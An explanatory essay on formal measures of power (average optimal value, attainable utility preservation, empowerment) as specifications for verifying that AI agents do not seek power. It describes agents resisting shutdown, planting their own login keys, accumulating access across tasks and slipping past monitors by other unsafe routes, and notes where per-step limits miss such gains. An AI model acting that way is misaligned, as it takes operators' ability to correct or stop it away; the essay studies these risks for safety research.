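# Formal measures of power as safety specifications for AI: average optimal value, attainable utility and empowerment

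## What would it mean to verify that an AI system does not seek power?

In AI safety research, an AI system seeks power when it gains resources, escapes oversight or resists shutdown beyond what its task requires. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gives roughly this definition. The worry is that power helps with so many goals that a capable system might gather it whatever its designers intended, and that people might then be unable to correct the system or turn it off.

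Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs and machines, whereas testing only samples their behaviour. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists device drivers and the protocols that keep a processor's memory caches consistent among the field's traditional successes. Proving that an AI system does not seek power would first require defining power precisely enough for a program to compute it.

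Power has several formal definitions. Average optimal value is, roughly, how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. Attainable utility is how well it could do at one chosen goal, and designers can penalise an agent for actions that change that value. Empowerment, which comes from information theory, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later and does not depend on any goal. Some newer measures track how much power the people around the system keep.

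### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes as input a model of the system, a model of the system's environment, and a property. In the scheme described in *Sciduction* (2012), it outputs yes or no. Some tools add a certificate to a yes, which lets a separate checker confirm the answer without repeating the search that found it.

The usual verification task for neural networks is narrower. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard problem as a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs, and a time limit. A typical problem gives the tool a network that reads handwritten digits, a single image, and a small number ε. The tool must either prove that every image within ε of the original gets the same label or produce one that gets a different label. It earns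 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

Verification is attractive because a proof that "no such image exists" covers far more images than anyone could test. Azarm and colleagues tested seven frontier language models by putting them in charge of a simulated Linux machine, for 2,800 tasks in all. Language models judged the logs, and after correcting for the judges' errors, the researchers estimated power-seeking rates of between 0 and about 5 percent, depending on the model. These rates describe only those tasks, and a model with an estimated rate of zero could still seek power on the next one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before release, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of launch. A proof leaves no untested cases, but it holds only for the models of the system and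 environment on which it is based.

### Why a list of permitted outputs falls short

The kind of property used for the digit-reader, which allows only certain outputs for certain inputs, does not carry over directly to power-seeking. One task in *SysAdmin* is to make sure that a machine accepts remote logins by cryptographic key only. A power-seeking model does this and also adds its own key to the administrator's account, so that it can log in again later. If the administrator had asked for that key to be added, the same command would have carried out the task.

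A rule that covers both the instruction and the command can distinguish these two cases, but it can't establish whether the key opens a throwaway test machine or the server that runs a hospital's records, because the instruction and the command may not include that information. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that a verifier without a model of the world can check only how outputs relate to inputs, but safety depends on how outcomes relate to inputs.

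A model can also accumulate power over time. It might save a small tool in a permanent folder during one task and a password during another, and neither step need look suspicious. Azarm and colleagues run ten tasks in a row in one conversation, partly to catch this accumulation. Checks on individual actions are weak at detecting it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of agents built on language models and finds that monitoring agents as they run gives guarantees only for single steps or short stretches. In one of those studies, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study of agents that handle transactions, so the figures may not apply to other agents, but those agents also seem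 likely to find unsafe routes around a monitor.

One approach is to verify the software through which the agent acts. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, did this for PocketFlow, a small framework that connects language models to tools. They assume that the model may return any action, and give a machine-checked proof that the framework lets through only the effects its policy allows. This can rule out a named effect, such as tampering with a monitoring system, for any model, provided that all the agent's effects pass through the framework. But whoever writes the policy has to name the forbidden effects in advance, and an agent may gain many options through effects that nobody thought to forbid. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, explains why the list is hard to complete. Unlike an ordinary program, which follows code fixed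 in advance, an agent works out its course of action at run time from goals, observations and memory.

A measure of power would attach a number to the situation the agent has reached, by whatever route it got there.

### A model of an agent and its surroundings

Most of the measures start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an environment that lists its possible states, the actions available to the agent in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Earlier history makes no difference unless the modeller includes it in the state.

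A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward function puts a number on each state, and it serves as the formal stand-in for a goal. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − γ). That is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so a γ near 1 describes a far-sighted agent. The optimal value of a state is the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can obtain from there:

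V\*(s) = max over policies of E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) separates the environment from the reward. It holds the states, actions and transition probabilities fixed and examines what happens as the goal varies. This makes it possible to discuss an agent's power without knowing the agent's goal.

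One small example can illustrate all the measures. An agent runs on a machine that will shut down at a scheduled time. It starts in state S, where it can either do nothing and let the shutdown happen or disable the shutdown. Disabling it takes the agent to a hub, H, where it can choose one of three outcomes. Every move succeeds with certainty, and every outcome is permanent.

| State | Action | Next state |
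|---|---|---|
| S | do nothing | D (shut down) |
| S | disable | H (hub) |
| H | pick 1, 2 or 3 | A1, A2 or A3 |
| D, A1, A2, A3 | any | the same state, forever |

An agent rewarded only in A2 does best to disable the shutdown and then pick 2, while one rewarded only in D does best to do nothing. Turner and colleagues likewise represent shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave.

### Having power, gaining it and seeking it

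Discussions of power-seeking run together three ideas that a specification has to keep apart.

An agent's power depends on its situation and not on what it goes on to do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats power as the ability to influence how probable various outcomes are. An agent has more power the wider the range of probabilities it could bring about. Once an agent no longer exists, it can't influence the outcome, so only one probability distribution over outcomes is left. In the example, an agent at D has one possible ending and an agent at H has three. An agent still at S has four, because it can also reach D.

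Whether an action gains power depends on what it is compared with. Compared with doing nothing, disabling the shutdown is a clear gain, because it leaves three possible endings instead of one. Compared with the agent's position a moment earlier, it is a small loss, because it gives up ending D. Both comparisons are valid. Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more power than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much power.

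They use the word "seeks", but the definition leaves out motive. In the everyday sense, an agent seeks power when it chooses an action because the action brings power. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal test for "because". Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made the other action just as good for the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a robot resists shutdown in order to fetch coffee. If it were guaranteed to stay on anyway, it would not need to resist, so it intended to stay on. In another, a man burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would still burn down the garage if the car were guaranteed to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

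Suppose two agents disable the scheduled shutdown. One has a reward waiting in A2. It would have been just as satisfied doing nothing if the machine were going to keep running anyway, so by this test it intended to stay on. The other agent has the job of clearing old entries out of the machine's task scheduler, and the shutdown was one of those entries. It would still have had a reason to delete the entry if the machine had been guaranteed to stay on. Only the first agent sought power, although both gain the same amount. But applying the test requires knowing how the agent itself represents the world and what it values, or observing how its behaviour changes when the circumstances do.

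Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a related distinction between the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals and the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks the literature should explain more clearly what "power-seeking" means. Verification requires such an explanation because a verifier can only check a notion that someone has written down.

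### Three forms of specification

A *ceiling* requires that the agent's power stay at or below some number in every state the agent can reach. The result depends on what "can" means. If it covers anything the agent's available actions could bring about, then H is reachable in the example, and every agent fails a ceiling set below H's power, including one that would never touch the shutdown. Such a check tests the deployment, specifically how much power the operators have put within reach. If "can" covers only what happens under the agent's actual policy, an agent that does nothing at S never reaches H. But by a bare count of possible endings, S offers more than H, so any ceiling low enough to exclude H also excludes the starting point.

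A *change limit* forbids any action that raises the agent's power by more than a set amount above a baseline. The baseline might be the current state or inaction. In their tests, Azarm and colleagues use a third, the minimum resources and permissions that the task needs. When power is measured by counting endings, a strict limit forbids "disable" in the example if the baseline is inaction, but permits it if the baseline is the current state. An inaction baseline also requires the verifier to reason about what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues allow such counterfactual questions in a safety specification, and note that reward functions typically can't express them. Any limit on single steps is weak against small gains that add up, since a thousand permitted increases of one unit raise power by a thousand units.

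A *floor* protects people directly by requiring that the power of some person or group never drops below a set level. Turner and colleagues cite experiments with games in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved as an adversary, and other work in which agents that maximised it were helpful. They add that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking by an agent disempowers others. So a ceiling on the machine's power does not guarantee a floor for people. A system could lock someone out of their own files without gaining anything. The running example contains a scheduled shutdown but no person with choices to make, so it would need one before it could express a floor.

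All three forms need a dynamics model, which is the verifier's description of how the environment responds to actions. For a floor, this model must include how people act and respond. All three also need a horizon, either a number of steps or a discount rate, and the choice of horizon can change the result. Starting from S, the agent can be in two states after one step, D or H, and in four after two steps. Starting from H, it can be in three states after either one step or two. If power is measured by simply counting reachable states, disabling the shutdown therefore increases the agent's power relative to the current state at a one-step horizon but decreases it at a two-step horizon.

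The specification must also state which goals, if any, it uses to measure power. Average optimal value requires a probability distribution over reward functions, and attainable utility requires one or more reward functions chosen by the designer. Empowerment requires no reward function, but its user must still decide which later states or observations count as different. Finally, the specification must define whose power it covers. "The agent" may be one running copy of a model or all of them together. "Humans" may be the operator, the users or everyone the system affects, and guaranteeing one group a minimum level of power can reduce another group's power. For example, an operator who can stop the system at any moment has more power than one who can't, but the users who rely on the system may have less.

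## How does average optimal value measure power?

Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They therefore average optimal value over many goals, make two corrections, and call the result POWER.

### From one goal to many

In the shutdown example, if an agent gets a reward of 1 per step in A2 and 0 elsewhere, its optimal value is 0 at D and γ/(1 − γ) at H, because it reaches A2 one step after H. If the reward is only in D, D has the higher optimal value, so we can't tell from a single goal whether H or D gives more power.

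The remedy is to average the optimal value over reward functions drawn at random from a probability distribution, called the goal distribution. In the simplest goal distribution, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent at D receives D's reward, which averages 1/2 per step. An agent at H can go to whichever of A1, A2 and A3 has the highest reward. The chance that all three rewards fall below a number v is v³, so the average of the largest is 3/4. For k independent draws, it is k/(k + 1).

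The agent chooses the best policy for each goal, and only then is the value averaged over goals. If the agent had to commit to a policy before the goal was drawn, it would average 1/2 per step whatever it did, and H would be no better than D. The difference between 1/2 and 3/4 comes from being able to choose a policy that suits the goal.

### The two corrections

With γ at 0.5, the average optimal value is 1 at D and 1.25 at H. With γ at 0.99, it is 50 at D and 74.75 at H. These numbers are awkward measures of power because they include the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't affect, and because they generally grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

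Subtracting the current state's reward deals with the first problem. Under independent uniform rewards, this lowers every state's average by 1/2, so their ranking stays the same. The subtraction matters when the goals favour particular states. For example, if every goal gave a reward of 10 for a single moment at H, then without the subtraction an agent at H would look powerful just because it had arrived there.

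What remains is future reward, with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns this total into a weighted average, on the same scale as the rewards themselves:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ], where the average runs over reward functions R

D now has a POWER of 1/2 and H a POWER of 3/4, for any γ. Turner and colleagues also prove an equivalent form that is often easier to think with, in which POWER is the rescaled value, averaged over goals, of the state the agent moves to next if it makes the best move for each goal. POWER assumes that the agent always acts optimally, though there is a variant for imperfect agents.

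### Visit distributions as a list of options

Turner and colleagues use visit distributions to describe an agent's options. Counting actions would be misleading, because at D every action has the same result. A visit distribution lists, for one policy and one starting state, the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. With γ = 0.5, an agent that starts at H and picks action 2 visits H once, and its discounted visits to A2 add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Picking 1 or 3 gives the same list with A1 or A3 in place of A2. So H has three visit distributions, D has one, and S has four.

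The value of a policy from a starting state is the sum of every state's reward multiplied by the policy's visits to that state. The optimal value is the largest such sum for any visit distribution available from the starting state. This separates the environment, which determines the available distributions, from the goal, which determines which of them is best.

Some options never affect an agent's optimal value. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states, alternating between them can't beat staying in the better one. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated, and a program that computes POWER can skip them.

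Three states illustrate how POWER depends on the agent's options when each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1]. The agent can never leave the first state, and that state's POWER is 1/2. In the second, the agent can stay or move to a neighbour from which it must return immediately, and POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), where γ is the discount factor. In the third, the agent can stay or move to a neighbour and remain there, and POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

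The middle formula is for a state from which the agent can have the better of two rewards at every odd-numbered step but is back where it started at every even-numbered step. The state's POWER is therefore close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent and falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. This state and the one in the last formula both offer two options that are not dominated, so counting those options would rank the two states equally. POWER also reflects how much of its time the agent can spend in states that serve its goal.

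### The shutdown example in full

From S the agent can reach D in one step and the other three endings in two, through H. With independent uniform rewards, the definition gives a POWER at S of 2/3 + γ/24 + 11γ²/120.

| State | Endings within reach | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER at γ = 0.9 | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (shut down) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H (hub) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
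| S (start) | 4 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The ranking of S and H reverses at a γ of about 0.75. A short-sighted agent does better at H, where the three endings are only one step away. A far-sighted agent loses little from the extra step and does better at S, which also keeps D available. Counting reachable states at one step and at two showed the same reversal.

The value of 4/5 at S comes from four equally promising endings, but fewer endings can give the same value. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) gives an example with three endings, one of which has a reward distributed like the larger of two uniform draws. That ending counts as two, so the expected maximum is again 4/5.

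Tarsney considers a related measure, the highest probability with which the agent can land in a given set of endings, averaged over all sets. The example has 16 sets. An agent at D can land in 8 of them, an agent at H in 14, and an agent at S in 15, which gives 1/2, 7/8 and 15/16. This measure equals POWER in the far-sighted limit under a different goal distribution, in which a coin toss makes each ending worth 0 or 1. The three states keep the same ranking here, but their values change, so a numerical limit means little until the specification fixes the goal distribution.

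Thorstad objects that an agent has more power in this sense whenever it is better placed to reach its goals, even if its goal is to save the whales. That seems right, and it limits what a safety engineer can learn from a POWER value. H scores 3/4 whether its three endings are ways of running a hospital's servers or ways of sitting idle. The measure would reflect power over other people only if the model's states and the goals in the average represented it.

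### Properties a verifier could use

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is Lipschitz continuous in the discount rate γ from 0 to 1, meaning that some constant caps how fast it can change. POWER therefore has a definite value in the limit as γ approaches 1, and a comparison that holds there by a clear margin also holds for γ close enough to 1. Their proof doesn't give the size of the constant, so a verifier would have to work it out for each model. In the example, the POWER of S changes by at most 0.225 per unit of γ. S leads H by 0.05 in the limit, so it must still lead for every γ above 0.78, which is not far from the true crossing point.

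Turner's thesis makes the stronger claim that the ranking of states by POWER stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. The proof relies on Lipschitz continuity, but a Lipschitz function can cross zero infinitely often, so the result needs further argument for unusual goal distributions. For S and H, the difference in POWER is quadratic in γ and crosses zero once between 0 and 1.

POWER can't exceed the highest reward in any state, averaged over goals. It reaches that limit if the agent can get to any state in one step and stay there. Under independent uniform rewards, the limit is n/(n + 1) for n states, or 6/7 in the example. Turner adds a lower limit for independent and identically distributed rewards, which is the average reward of a single state. POWER therefore lies between 1/2 and 1 when rewards are independent and uniform.

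That narrow range makes thresholds hard to set. Going from one permanent ending to three raises POWER by 0.25, while going from 99 to 999 raises it by only 0.009, from 0.99 to 0.999. A change limit of 0.01 would flag the first change but not the second, although many people would find the second more alarming. The definition allows rescaling, for instance to 1/(1 − POWER), which equals k + 1 for k immediately available permanent endings, but a designer would have to choose the scale and defend it.

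The last property concerns reversible moves. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 0.01. A verifier can therefore calculate POWER for one state and use the result for its neighbour, with a small tolerance. But POWER also barely changes when a far-sighted agent gains or loses something it can pick up and put down at will. If an agent can copy an administrator's key in one step and delete the copy in one step, its POWER is almost the same with the key as without it, because it could have had the key at any time.

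### Why a far-sighted agent's POWER cannot rise

The case of the key illustrates a general result. As γ approaches 1, no action can raise POWER in expectation, in any finite MDP and under any goal distribution with bounded rewards. This follows from the standard optimality equation for average reward.

For a fixed reward function, let g(s) be the highest long-run average reward per step that the agent can get starting from s. According to *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), the difference between V\*(s) and g(s)/(1 − γ) approaches a finite limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying this difference by 1 − γ shows that (1 − γ)V\*(s) approaches g(s). So in the limit, POWER at s is g(s) averaged over reward functions.

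The best average can depend on where the agent starts. In the example, an agent with a reward of 1 in A2 alone has a g of 1 at S and at H, and 0 at D. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the optimality equations for models of this kind, which compare the averages available after each action before they consider anything else. The reward from any one step vanishes in a long-run average, which leaves:

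g(s) = max over actions of E[ g(s′) ], where s′ is the next state

An action that is not the best can only do worse, so g(s) is at least E[g(s′)] for every action. Averaging both sides over the goal distribution preserves the inequality:

POWER(s) ≥ E[ POWER(s′) ], for every action, as γ approaches 1

The same holds at every later step, so POWER can't rise in expectation under any policy. Turner and colleagues don't draw this consequence for specifications, but one of their lemmas gives a lower bound on a state's POWER in terms of the POWER of the states that follow it, and this bound reduces to the same inequality in the limit.

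Intuitively, a perfectly patient agent's measured power already includes everything it could ever reach, so taking over a data centre that it could have taken over all along adds nothing. Acting can only remove possibilities, and it does so whenever different goals would have called for different actions.

In the example, POWER therefore leads to the same two results as counting endings. Disabling the shutdown lowers POWER from 4/5 to 3/4, so a rule like "never increase POWER" permits the move. A comparison with inaction flags it, because inaction leads to D, where POWER is 1/2.

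An inaction baseline works here only because a shutdown is scheduled. If doing nothing left the agent at S, the comparison would be between H at 3/4 and S at 4/5, and it would flag nothing. The inequality makes this general. Wherever inaction leaves the state unchanged, the inaction baseline is the same as the current state, so a perfectly far-sighted POWER measure flags no action, not even seizing an administrator's account. An inaction baseline can catch only an agent keeping options that it would otherwise have lost. That includes resisting shutdown but excludes much of what people mean by seeking power.

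In a deterministic model, by contrast, a verifier can check a ceiling at the start state alone, because POWER in the limit is never higher at a reachable state than at the start. The drawback already seen with H and S therefore extends to every reachable state, since a ceiling that excludes one also excludes the start.

The inequality holds only on average, so POWER can still rise by chance in a single run. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to H or D with equal probability. Its POWER is 5/8, but half the time the next state has a POWER of 3/4. Under independent uniform rewards, the excess of POWER over 1/2 is never negative and never rises in expectation, so Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the chance that it ever reaches a given level. For example, an agent that starts with a POWER of 0.6 has at most a one in four chance of ever reaching 0.9.

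Under independent uniform rewards, the lemma of Turner and colleagues implies that one step can raise expected POWER by no more than (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 when γ is 0.99. Small rises can accumulate, however. For a corridor of 100 steps that offers no choices and ends at a hub like H, Turner's formula for delays gives a POWER of about 0.59 at the entrance and 0.75 at the hub. No single step adds more than 0.0025, so the whole journey would stay within a limit of 0.005 per step. With γ at 0.5, the last step alone adds 0.125 and would exceed that limit, but an agent ten steps from the hub has almost the same POWER as one that can never reach it.

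## What does attainable utility preservation limit?

POWER averages over goals, so it does not change if an action makes one goal easier to reach and another harder by the same amount. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures the change in an agent's ability to achieve each goal separately, and penalises both increases and decreases. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced AUP to avoid side effects, such as a factory robot breaking expensive equipment.

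Designers often give an agent the wrong reward function and have to correct it, but a correction comes too late if the agent has already broken equipment. Nobody knows the correct reward function in advance, but an agent that can still pursue many other goals can probably pursue that one too. Side effects remain common in current systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks and found changes the user had not authorised in 15.2 percent of runs.

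### The penalty

The designer chooses a finite set of auxiliary reward functions. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for auxiliary reward i. The method also needs an action ∅ that does nothing. The penalty adds up the differences between acting and doing nothing:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Doubling every auxiliary reward would double this sum without changing which outcomes the rewards favour, so Turner and colleagues divide it by a scale. If the auxiliary rewards are positive, the scale can be the total value available after doing nothing:

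SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent maximises a combined reward, in which R is the task reward and λ sets how much the penalty counts:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

In the shutdown example, take γ = 0.9 and four auxiliary rewards, each of which gives 1 per step in a different one of A1, A2, A3 and D. If the agent disables the shutdown, it can be in A1 two steps later, so the value for A1's reward is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. If it does nothing, it cannot reach A1 and the value is 0. The same holds for A2 and A3. For D, the value is 9 if the agent does nothing and 0 if it disables the shutdown. The penalty for disabling is therefore 3 × 8.1 + 9 = 33.3. SCALE is 9, so the scaled penalty is 3.7.

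Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for becoming more able to reach a goal, as well as for becoming less able. Turner and colleagues chose to penalise absolute change because an agent that foresees a shutdown could otherwise hide from its operators without penalty. Suppose the designer used only the rewards for A1, A2 and A3 and penalised only decreases. The penalty for disabling the shutdown would then be 0, because doing so raises three values and lowers none. With absolute changes, the penalty is 24.3. (SCALE would be 0 in this case, so the designer would need a different scale, such as the penalty for some mild action.)

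With D's reward back in the set, even a decrease-only penalty is 9. The result depends on whether the model treats shutdown as a state that some goals favour or as the end of all reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) found the same dependence in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They report that their decrease-only agents disabled an off switch that would have ended the episode, but note that this result does not apply to a test in which interruption leaves the agent stuck in place.

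### Cheap gains and expensive losses

AUP penalises absolute changes in attainable utility, but it penalises losses far more heavily than most gains. Suppose that doing nothing leaves the agent where it is, and that auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1. Moving to a better state can then raise the value of an auxiliary goal by at most 1, because the agent's current value already includes reaching that state one step later. A loss can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), because the agent may never recover from it. This limit is 250 at γ = 0.996, the setting in the first AUP experiments.

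This is the goal-by-goal version of the result that a far-sighted agent's POWER cannot rise. An agent that seizes an administrator's account without closing off anything else incurs a penalty of at most 1 per auxiliary reward, however much the account lets it do. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a related bound for reversible changes. If the agent can get from either state to the other within k steps, the values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). For a key that the agent can copy or delete in one step, this bound is 1.

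AUP mainly limits irreversible change. As with a POWER penalty with an inaction baseline, the only gains it penalises heavily are options the agent would otherwise have lost. In his thesis, Turner likewise presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says he has no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking. An agent can also get around the limit on impact, for instance by building a helper whose abilities the penalty does not count.

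### What counts as doing nothing?

Krakovna and colleagues separate two design choices: the baseline, and the measure of deviation from it. Their own measure, relative reachability, predates AUP. The reachability of state y from state x is γ raised to the number of steps the journey takes, averaged over chance under the best policy. It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all states:

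d(current; baseline) = (1/number of states) × Σ_y max( reach(baseline, y) − reach(current, y), 0 )

In the example, disabling the shutdown makes only D less reachable than it would be after doing nothing, so the measure is 1/6. AUP generalises this idea from reaching states to earning arbitrary rewards.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it works poorly when the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored, so agents trained with this baseline, using either relative reachability or AUP, took the sushi off the belt. The shutdown example has a similar problem. With the four auxiliary rewards, being at H differs from being at S by 11.7 in total, while being shut down differs by 25.3, so this baseline penalizes accepting the shutdown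 more than the step that prevents it.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. It handles the sushi case, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it fails when the task is to prevent something. In another grid, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step the vase stays whole. The agents in these tests took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

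Turner and colleagues therefore introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and can't reduce it by undoing the rescue.

The stepwise baseline can penalize an action too little when its effect is delayed. Suppose the agent is one step before S and can disable the shutdown now or at S. For A1, disabling now is worth 8.1 and waiting is worth 7.29, because the optimal policy for A1 would disable the shutdown at the next step. The three A rewards together add only 2.43 to the penalty, compared with 24.3 at S. To fix this, the designer can use a model to simulate doing nothing for several more steps after each choice, then compare the values at the end, when the machine is running in one simulation and shut down in the other.

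### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five gridworlds, where an agent moves around a small grid. Each gridworld had one side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting the rescued vase back, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task. The researchers subtracted 2 points from its score if it caused the side effect, but the agent never observed this deduction.

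By default, they used 30 auxiliary rewards, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. Most versions planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. One version learned from experience without a model, and the researchers averaged its performance over 50 trials.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
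| AUP, stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, no model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The agent without a model failed the off-switch task because the shutdown came two steps in, and a one-step comparison gave only a small penalty for preventing it. This is the most worrying result in the table for a safety case, since an agent in an unfamiliar setting will often lack an accurate model to look ahead with.

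More encouragingly, five random auxiliary rewards were enough in the crate world. If the values of different goals were unrelated, a designer would expect to need an enormous number before one happened to resemble "leave the crate where it can still move". Turner and colleagues take the result as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, at least in small grids, where a cornered crate is an obstacle to many goals.

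The 2020 study tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. SafeLife has billions of states and many possible side effects, so random rewards over states were impractical. Instead, the researchers trained a small network to compress the screen into a single number, used that number as the only auxiliary reward, and trained a second network to learn the value function for that reward. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells unrelated to its task.

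Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, AUP caused 72.2 percent fewer side effects on the easiest building task. On a version with more green cells, it caused 37 percent fewer side effects but also earned less reward. On a task with randomly appearing cells, it caused 61 percent fewer side effects and earned 11 percent more reward. On a task that involved removing cells, it cut side effects by only a quarter. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP on two of the tasks, but the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward on the task with random cells.

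These reductions are useful, but the side effects remained far from zero, and the researchers tested the agents only in the environments where the agents had trained. Using more than two auxiliary rewards made the results worse, the opposite of the pattern in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. The penalty also relied on a learned estimate of attainable utility, and nobody bounded the estimate's error, which would make verification harder.

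### A justification that points the other way

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) later asked what problem AUP solves, in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. In their model, the agent begins without knowing its true goal, and a person reveals it later. Until then, the best policy trades off the average reward over the possible goals against the agent's POWER when it learns the true one.

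So the ideal agent in this model keeps its POWER high. In the shutdown example with independent uniform rewards, every state has the same average reward, so only POWER matters. If the person will reveal the goal one step from now, the agent should disable the shutdown, because POWER is 0.75 at H and 0.5 at D. AUP's absolute penalty discourages disabling the shutdown, but the theory behind AUP recommends it. That recommendation depends on the assumption that the person's message always gets through, whatever the agent does. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising its own POWER may prevent people from correcting it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options.

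They also tested AUP by revealing one of 1,000 random goals after ten steps. In the crate world, the AUP agent did better than an unpenalised agent on 78 percent of the goals. In the world with the person, it did better on only 49 percent, and they were unsure why the results differed. Replacing the absolute value with a plain difference, which penalises net gains and rewards net losses, produced the same behaviour in both worlds. They concede that the choice of baseline and of absolute value "remains more of an art than a science".

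### Objections to impact penalties

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the most detailed published criticism in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They point out that doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent driving on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash. One consequence, which Krakovna and colleagues had already noted, is that if the baseline at every moment is a crash, the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

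*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) replies that the baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe. If the default outcome is bad, the agent did not cause it, so it is not a side effect. This works as a definition of side effects, but it is less useful to someone certifying a car, who needs to know that the car will not crash and cares little whether the crash would have happened anyway.

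Undoing an effect is also sometimes the right thing to do. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that may knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction with simulated futures, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the agent would be rewarded for closing the door, but also for returning the rescued vase to the belt. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which effects the task was meant to produce. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, and say that extending this to tasks without a clear goal state is an open problem.

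The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. In their example of a chemical plant, a penalty on the mass of waste could favour a process with a little toxic waste over one with a lot of harmless oxygen. With AUP, the designer can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect such differences, but must then specify what matters, which random rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

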